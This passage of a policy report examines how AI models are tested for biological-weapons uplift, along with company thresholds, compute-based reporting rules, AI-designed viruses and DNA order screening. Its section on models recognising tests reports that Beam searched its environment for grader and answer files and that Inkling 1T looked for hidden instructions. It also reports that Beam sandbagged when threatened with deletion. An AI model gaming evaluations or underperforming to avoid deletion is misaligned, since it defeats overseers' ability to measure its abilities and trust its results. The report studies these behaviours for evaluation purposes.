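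Test scores also depend on small technical choices. When Anthropic updated the way it runs the virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59 percent, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means very little.

Expert red-teaming costs more because it takes up specialists' time. To test Mythos 5.1, experts in virology, biosecurity and weapons defense worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, the overall rating depends heavily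 on who is on the panel.

Expert red-teamers can find abilities that no benchmark covers, because they can follow up anything that looks promising. But they have no comparison group, so they can only estimate how much difference the model made. They also tend to overstate the help a novice would get. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Red-teaming can also understate what a model can do, if the model has an ability that none of the experts thinks to look for.

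A planning trial adds a comparison group. Some participants write a plan for a hypothetical attack with the model's help, and others write one without it. Experts then grade the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, as listed by Gupta and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The ratios also don't show how good the plans were. A ratio of 2.53 could describe a rise from 10 to 25 percent of the available marks, which would still be a very poor plan, or a rise from 35 to 89 percent.

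These trials tend to overstate how close people are to making a weapon, because nobody has to carry out the plan. But participants get only hours or days, while a real attacker might spend months, and they have less reason to persist. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should decide in advance what would count as a worrying result. In their study for Amazon, they first defined who counted as a non-expert, how many casualties a scenario had to involve, and what they would treat as a material improvement. A company that skips this step can decide that its results are acceptable after seeing them.

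Laboratory trials are the most expensive tests and come closest to measuring the actual risk. They tend to miss real effects because few beginners succeed at hard tasks and the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Tasks can also be too easy. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI completed most of the protocol, which left AI little room to help. The researchers argued that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do, not just seek a yes-or-no verdict. They noticed, for example, that AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which caused a lot of confusion. Small studies are useful for finding such effects, but these findings don't settle whether a company should release a model.

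### What goes wrong in trials with people

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind. Several of the problems they describe affect both planning and laboratory trials.

Control groups without AI are getting harder to set up because so many ordinary tools now include it. Participants in these groups can also cheat. One interviewee pointed out that the control group in a drug trial would struggle to get the drug, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Cheating makes the two groups more alike, which hides some of the benefit of AI. Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how well they do. Developers sometimes change a model during a study without telling anyone, so researchers end up measuring a mixture of versions.

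Most of these problems have at least partial remedies. Researchers can train all participants to use AI beforehand. They can also offer an amnesty afterward to participants who admit to cheating, and then exclude those results. Keeping the model fixed requires the developer's cooperation.

Researchers can study only one or two of the many routes an attacker could take, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. A trial also measures how well people use a model now, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer can't withdraw them later.

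### The Beam trial

In November 2026, before it released the open-weight model Beam, the American AI company Reflection had to decide whether Beam would add to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial that involved planning but no laboratory work. The 20 participants had no scientific background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus, and an expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

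The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, where a lower score means less help to an attacker. Most of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

If we count only whether each person scored above zero, one of ten did with Beam and two of ten did with Kimi K3. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these rates run from under 1 percent to about 45 percent for Beam and from about 3 to 56 percent for Kimi K3. If the true rates were 10 and 20 percent, researchers would need about 155 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test.

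Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because every participant had an AI model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. The zeros suggest that most untrained people make no progress in five hours with either model. But a would-be attacker might resemble the person who scored 56, and the trial can't show how much of that score was due to the person and how much to Kimi K3.

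The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. The benchmark results fit that rating fairly well, since Beam came eighth of 13 models on two of the four knowledge tests and first by less than half a point on another. However, the rating only means that Beam is about as dangerous as its rivals. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the standard of comparison keeps rising and people stop noticing how much models' abilities have grown.

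### Turning results into a decision

Companies try to decide in advance how they will respond to a worrying test result. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. The table paraphrases the three leading companies' thresholds for biology. OpenAI's come from its framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from its framework of September 2025.

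| Company and threshold | Who the model would help | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Take the place of the rare experts the team would need to develop a new kind of weapon |
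| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

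Google DeepMind's threshold for biology depends on how much harm would follow, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues found the same difference in the two companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, and noted that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. This could also happen with the biology thresholds.

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids the boiling frog problem because the baseline doesn't move when a rival releases a better model. A fixed baseline is the right choice for deciding whether a danger exists, but a moving one, like Reflection's, is better for deciding whether holding back a particular model would reduce that danger. A company needs to ask both questions, because a danger can exist even when holding back one model wouldn't reduce it.

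These definitions use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and none includes a test score. The company decides when a model fits a definition.

Anthropic was the first to act on its threshold. It introduced stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below the company's threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

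All three companies therefore acted before they had proof, which was sensible given how weak the tests are. Active Site's trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A company that waited for a statistically significant result from a similar trial would fail to add safeguards to a model with that effect about 64 percent of the time. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement generally bias decisions toward finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and recommends intermediate warning levels. Google DeepMind's early-warning level is an example.

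### The findings on the newest models

Since 2025, attention has moved to the higher thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also acknowledges that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Mythos 5.1 followed in September. It scored 81 and 87 percent on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 80 notable. On an RNA sequence design task, it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic also ran an exercise in defending a crop against an engineered disease. All five teams had the model and an expert in using it, but two included a specialist in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists.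 The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

This last result casts some doubt on Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of CB-2, because that threshold is about replacing rare expertise. However, there was no comparison team working without AI, so the result may not be entirely due to the model. Anthropic based its decision mainly on weaknesses that testers had noticed. The model rarely had an original idea, gave overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and stated guesses as if they were firm figures. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading scientist, but they are judgments by a small number of people, with no score to compare with the next model's.

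The results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released to vetted organizations in November 2026, show a modest improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main ones. In a 16-hour exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. If the graders were right, the model made the work about seven times faster, since 16 hours is two working days. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

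Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these documents, agrees with the decision but doubts that the method will give warning before a model advances suddenly. He also wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its decision, which is a reasonable request. Anthropic could say in advance that it would treat a particular feasibility score from two separate panels as crossing the threshold unless it published a reason not to. A company might object that a fixed number would suggest more precision than the tests have and would tempt its staff to aim just below it. But this rule would still leave room for judgment, and outsiders could see when the company had used it.

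The evidence on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also mixed. In SecureBio's tests it did far better than experts on practical virology but worse than its predecessors on molecular biology.

A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold may change less than it seems. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than earlier models even though it had placed neither in CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A threshold also does not determine how strict the safeguards are. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent in August 2026 because too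 many of them were harmless, but continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### When every model passes

A benchmark becomes saturated when models score so well that it no longer usefully distinguishes between them. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent, above the expert reference score of 31 percent.

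Passing a benchmark is almost no evidence of danger if nearly all harmless models pass it too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass a certain benchmark. If only 20 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 68 percent. If 95 percent of harmless models pass, it raises the chance only to 31 percent. Failing would still be strong evidence that the model is harmless, but new frontier models no longer fail.

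The obvious remedy is to write harder tests, as SecureBio did with the second version of its virology test, but it is difficult to keep up with the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the newest automated test Anthropic used for CB-2 was from May 2026. The reviewers urge the company to develop new ones with outside partners, run larger tests with people, and commission independent risk assessments. A harder test also helps only if it measures the right thing. Anthropic plans to drop one of its DNA design tests because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

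Saturation has also changed how companies make decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of its system cards. This is a fair response to tests that no longer give clear results, but it makes the company's decisions harder for others to check.

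### Secrecy and self-assessment

Outsiders often can't check the tests either. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people running 16 studies, six of which were mainly about biology. Nine of the studies had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, because of security or commercial secrecy. One interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they were planning something or taking a multiple-choice exam. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared developers' reports with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and found that none fully met it.

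Developers have good reason to withhold the questions, the model's answers and the best plans, because these could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models. They have much less reason to withhold the number of participants, the time allowed, what the comparison group had access to, or the range of scores. Reflection published all of these for the Beam trial, so readers can see how little the trial shows. The results would have looked more convincing if the company had reported only the two averages.

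A bigger difficulty is that the developer usually sets the threshold, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. Anthropic itself ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the company's definition of CB-2 during 2026. There can be good reasons to revise a definition, and the new one may be stricter, but a company with a valuable model close to a threshold has a financial interest in where that threshold lies.

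The companies can reply that they took the cautious option in 2025, when nobody could have proved them wrong for doing otherwise. They also have outsiders do some of the testing. For instance, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics set and graded the RNA task, using unpublished data that could not have been in the model's training. This reduces the risk of biased grading, but the companies still make the final decision, and the outside testers depend on them for access to the next model.

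### Models that recognize a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, it may refuse dangerous requests more often during the test, and so look safer than it is. It could also give worse answers than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging.

During computer tasks on DNA design in Reflection's biology tests, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, scoring rules or expected answers. Another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, looked for hidden instructions. Neither found anything useful, and a third model got a perfect score on one of the tasks with hardly any such searching. This behavior differs from sandbagging because it suggests that a model is trying to score well, which would make it look more capable than it is in ordinary use.

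A separate experiment, not specific to biology, provides more direct evidence of sandbagging. Reflection told models that it would delete them if they turned out to have advanced knowledge, then checked whether they deliberately answered questions wrongly. Beam did this often enough to measure, while a similar model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did not. A monitoring system detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. However, the threat was explicit, and an ordinary biology test contains nothing like it.

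Current models outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so they are evidently not hiding all their knowledge. The possibility that a model is hiding some of its ability is a greater concern at the higher thresholds. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model lacked original ideas and good judgment, and a model could fake those weaknesses without giving an answer that a grader would mark wrong. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.1 did this. Anthropic says its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, but it lists this as a limitation of its work on models acting against their developers' wishes, not of its work on biology.

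Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Reflection compared how often Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary conversations. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. But Reflection acknowledges that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Developers can also train a copy of the model on the task itself, which makes an ability harder to hide. Trials with human participants also offer some protection, because people ask the model questions over several hours, which looks more like ordinary use.

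### Government testers

Government bodies could address several of these problems, since they don't profit from a release and can keep dangerous results secret without leaving the company as the only judge of the results. The two main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States.

The UK institute uses all four kinds of test to check models for chemical and biological misuse, among other risks. It also tries to get past companies' safeguards. In 2025 it tried to bypass OpenAI's protections against biological misuse on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and reported weaknesses for the company to fix. The Commerce Department assigned CAISI to lead unclassified tests of risks to national security, and named biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons as the three priorities.

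The UK institute and CAISI publish much less than they test. In late 2024 they released joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which covered biology. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how models have improved in general, which is useful to policymakers but doesn't show whether a particular model was safe to release. CAISI's long 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek mainly covered performance, security and censorship. The reviews under the June 2026 executive order are classified.

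Neither body has had the legal power to delay a release. Both depend on developers for access before launch, and a developer that refuses access or dislikes the results can release the model anyway. Companies have still fixed problems that the testers found, and a warning from government experts would be awkward to ignore, particularly if it later became public. But that pressure works best when the public can learn of the warning, and most results stay private.

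## Can a rule pick out the models that matter?

Careful testing takes months and needs scarce experts, so a government that wanted to require it would first have to decide which models to test. Executive Order 14110 selected models by the amount of computation used to train them. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train. If the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order's text in the Federal Register required the secretary of commerce to replace both figures with technical conditions and keep those up to date.

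Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^23 operations would take about 530 chips running for a week, and 10^26 would take about 10,000 chips running for a year. A well-funded research group could reach the lower threshold, but hardly anyone except a large company could reach the higher one.

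### Counting the operations

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation from two numbers that developers often publish. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide the training data. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

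Evo 2 is a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. Each token is one letter of DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, built it with Stanford University, Nvidia and others. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives the figures for two versions. The formula gives the last three columns of the table.

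| Version | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Against 10^23 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times the threshold | About 2 percent of it |
| Smaller | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Almost exactly on it | About 0.1 percent of it |

The larger version is well above the biological threshold but far below the general one. A model trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.8 trillion parameters to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

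The estimate for the smaller version is too close to the threshold to show which side it falls on. If the 7 billion parameters are a rounded 6.9 billion, the estimate drops just below the threshold. The formula also leaves out some operations that depend on how much data a model processes at once, and Evo 2 can process a million letters. A regulator would need the developer's own records to settle a borderline case like this.

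The word "mainly" creates another gap. A company could train a general chatbot on a great deal of biological data, and as long as most of the data was not biological, only the higher threshold would apply.

### Powerful models below the general threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic released information that casts doubt on the higher threshold. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still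 have used more than 10^26.

Even so, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would have exempted some of the most capable models from reporting. Anthropic has given several of its models stronger biological safeguards since May 2025, so the exempt models could well include some that the company considers risky.

Thresholds go out of date like this because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take under 4 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold, with the same abilities. BackslashN worries that this could weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centers, since a smaller, unmonitored center might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

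Kaplan also reports that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. So a regulator without access to a company's records may not know which models are above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules in all three jurisdictions it examines depend on developers' self-reported figures.

A lower threshold, such as the 10^25 used in the European Union's AI Act, would catch more of these models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 in April 2025, compared with two above 10^26, and forecast that between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A government could easily handle a short notice about each of 300 models, but there aren't enough specialists to red-team them all.

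The same forecast considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would cover a fairly steady number of models, with a median of 14 to 16. That would keep the workload manageable, but it would have the same "boiling frog" problem as comparing each model with its latest rival, because the rule would stop covering a dangerous model once rivals had trained much bigger ones.

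### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this criticism. They accept that computation is a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risks, and that better training methods weaken the connection over time. They argue that no other measure is available so early. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The calculation costs almost nothing. A company that rents out computing power can check it without learning the developer's secrets, and small developers are exempt because they can't afford such large runs. Developers who use less computation to stay under the threshold usually get a weaker model, which partly serves the rule's purpose.

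They would use the threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models more closely. The results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs.

A threshold used as a filter can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having. A developer whose harmless model is above the threshold loses some time on paperwork and tests, but a dangerous model below it might go unexamined by anyone outside the company, which is a reason to set the threshold low. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore good evidence that 10^26 is now too high, but much weaker evidence against having a filter. The figures lapsed before the Commerce Department updated them.

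Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss as well, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would commit not to pass a given level of loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Loss reflects what a model has learned, regardless of how much computation that took, so a limit based on it should stay useful longer than a computation threshold. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to solve scientific problems. Because it is an average over all kinds of text, it would also reveal little about a model's knowledge of viruses. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

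### What biological design tools can do

General chatbots tend to get better at most things as developers use more computation, but the abilities of a biological design tool depend much more on its training data. Brixi and colleagues deliberately trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The model was bad at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and when the researchers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random.

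Evo 2 is far over the biological threshold but performs poorly on dangerous viruses, the subject that would worry a regulator most. A much smaller model trained on data from those viruses could fall under the threshold and pose a greater risk.

Biden's order called for a National Academies study of how AI could increase biological risks. The 2025 study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, found that existing tools could design fairly simple biological molecules, including toxins. The tools had only a limited ability to help modify an existing virus and could not design one from scratch. The study also found that too little data existed to train a tool to do that.

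Six months after that study, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that AI models from the same family as Evo 2 had generated complete genomes of working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They posted their results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* in the summer of 2026. According to a news report quoted in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026), the models generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made 285 of them in the laboratory, and 16, or about 6 percent, worked. Some of the 16 killed bacteria more effectively than the natural virus they resembled.

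The work has a clear medical purpose, because bacteriophages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Brian Hie, one of the researchers, emphasized that the model was meant to write the entire genome and that the team "didn't add anything".

Critics dispute how new the viruses are. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, describes them as entirely new to science but notes that they are more than 90 percent similar to known bacteriophages. *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks*, an online post about the research, withdrew its main argument after its writer noticed that figure. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a December 2026 post by a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, makes the fullest case that people had overstated the novelty. It compares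 the result to a chatbot retelling the story of a famous poem it has read many times in different words, which doesn't show that the chatbot can write poetry.

The 90 percent figure is compatible with both views. The natural virus has a genome of about 5,400 letters, so a design 90 percent similar to it differs in about 540 places. That many random changes would almost certainly stop a virus from working, so the model must have learned something about which changes a virus can survive. But natural bacteriophages also differ from their close relatives, and the model could have learned to combine changes that had already evolved, which would be impressive but far short of inventing a new kind of virus.

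If eukaryote is right, the National Academies' conclusion about designing viruses from scratch still holds. Even if the researchers' own description is fair, their result comes from a very small, well-studied virus that is harmless to people, and most of the selected designs failed. As Chan and colleagues noted, nobody has published a comparable result for a human pathogen.

Eukaryote doubts the novelty of this work but still considers it risky, and wants researchers to stop now, before it succeeds. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is developing. If regulators wait for a clear demonstration, they might have very little time to write a rule.

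### Developers outside the rules

Biden's order required "companies" to report on models. The next item in the order, on large computing clusters, applied to companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", so a court might well have concluded that the narrower wording was deliberate. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. If the order had still been in force, the Arc Institute could have argued that, as a nonprofit, it did not have to report the model, although Nvidia's part in the project would have complicated that argument.

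Universities and nonprofit institutes do much of the work on biological design tools. Their researchers have good reasons to publish everything, since other scientists can then check the work and build on it. Brixi and colleagues, for example, released Evo 2's parameters, code and training data. Few such research groups have a security team or a compliance department, and a program of expert testing that a large AI company could easily afford might use up much of a laboratory's budget. Applying the companies' duties unchanged to academics might therefore end a lot of harmless research.

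Open-weight models are hard to regulate whoever makes them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can improve the filters, block a user or withdraw the model. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses all these options once people download the weights. They can copy, change and share the model without the developer knowing, and they can disable its safeguards. Rules for large companies usually assume that the company still controls its product.

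Computation thresholds also work badly for models altered by additional training. Heim and Koessler report that this training usually takes only about 1 percent as much computation as the original. For the larger Evo 2, that would be roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the biological threshold unless the rule also counts the original training. A student with no connection to the developer might be the one who alters the model.

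This matters more the closer open-weight models are to the best closed ones, and Zhang cites an estimate that they trail by only six months to a year. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and according to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk.

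The federal government has considered restricting open-weight releases but has not done so. Biden's order called for a public consultation, and the Commerce Department recommended in its July 2024 report that the government monitor the risks for now. Zhang notes that government bodies recognize restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for doing it. Reflection compared Beam with rival models before releasing it, but no federal rule required the company to do so.

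### Capability tests, data controls and managed access

A rule could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, whatever its size and whoever built it. That would target the risk directly, but the government would still need a way to decide which models must be tested, which is what a computation threshold is meant to do. Zhang also cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

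Design tools are even harder to test than chatbots. A genome model can't answer the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, because it works with DNA letters instead of English. The most convincing way to find out whether a design works is to make it, as the bacteriophage researchers did, but doing that with a human pathogen could create the danger the test was meant to prevent. So researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes or on indirect measures, such as how well a model predicts known viral sequences. Brixi and colleagues found few earlier assessments of this kind.

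Another approach is to control the data. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose a system of tiers, like the safety levels that already limit work on the most dangerous pathogens to certain laboratories. Pappas reports that the system would restrict data that a model could use to learn how to make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease, or resist immunity and treatment. Most biological data would presumably stay open.

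Leaving one category of data out of Evo 2's training made the model bad at the corresponding task, which is some evidence that this can work. But Brixi and colleagues warn that later training could undo the effect. Berke notes that it is also unclear whether a model needs data on a particular virus to reproduce it or could learn to do so from data on other viruses. If it could, a government would have to restrict far more data, including much that vaccine researchers need. Data that are already public would remain available, so controls would mostly affect data from new experiments.

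A developer can also manage access by keeping a tool on its own servers and checking who uses it. The developer can then refuse suspicious requests and withdraw the tool if a problem appears. The Arc Institute's website for Evo 2 shows that this is feasible for a genome model, but anyone can also download Evo 2, so the website gives no control over misuse. Managed access costs money for as long as the tool is in use, and it prevents outside scientists from examining or adapting the model. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* argues that research of this kind must take place in the open.

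For design tools, a rule based on training data looks more promising than one based on computation. Universities and companies alike know before training starts whether they plan to use restricted data. Tools trained without such data could remain open, as Evo 2 is, and only the few trained with it would need managed access. The computation threshold would still be useful for chatbots, which learn from so much text that their developers can't easily separate out the dangerous parts.

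The 2026 federal policies require little of this from the people who build design tools. The July research policy mostly exempts computational work, the September accord covers only six companies, and the June order continues a largely voluntary approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Many academic developers depend on federal grants, so agencies with the authority could make data controls a condition of funding. Berke's impression is that American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what AI can do in biology before they act.

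## Can screening of DNA orders stop misuse?

An AI-designed genome is only a file until someone makes the DNA. Many laboratories order DNA online from companies that make it and ship it. Others use a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. Synthesis screening takes place before the customer has the material. The supplier finds out who the customer is and checks the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

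DNA order screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any, unlike a safeguard on a chatbot. That makes it useful against designs from open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released, and from university tools that federal AI policy mostly doesn't cover.

### Why people who disagree about AI agree on screening

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that chatbots help attackers much. Raj Panjabi worries more about AI, but both see serious obstacles in the physical stages of an attack. On either view, it makes sense to check orders at the DNA supplier.

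Screening also covers people who don't need AI to make a biological weapon. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that about 30,000 people worldwide could already assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This is one scientist's estimate, and nearly all of those people presumably do legitimate research. But if the estimate is roughly right, many people could make such a virus without a chatbot's help, and safeguards on chatbots would not stop any who tried.

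Invented figures can illustrate how much screening could reduce the risk. The hypothetical attacker described earlier has about a 0.66 percent chance of success without AI, and a 1 percent chance if AI makes every stage except the laboratory work certain. If screening then cut the chance of obtaining the material to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to 0.3 percent, less than half of what it was without AI or screening. The benefit depends on how many orders are screened and how accurately, and most of the disagreement about the current policy is about these two things.

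DNA companies have a commercial reason to want mandatory screening. Many American suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but some companies skip screening to save money, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's political momentum to this industry support, bipartisan agreement on national security, and several biosecurity incidents.

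### From voluntary guidance to a condition on grants

Concern about made-to-order DNA long predates chatbots. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. A federal biosecurity advisory board then recommended that the government develop a screening system, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. In 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders by a common protocol.

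The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and the final version in 2010. The draft, in the Federal Register (2009), attributed the concern partly to rapid advances in synthesis and to the fact that anyone could look up the genomes of pathogens. HHS issued new guidance in October 2023, a few weeks before President Biden's executive order on AI. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set baseline standards for the industry and best practices for everyone else involved. ("Nucleic acids" is the scientific term for DNA and RNA.)

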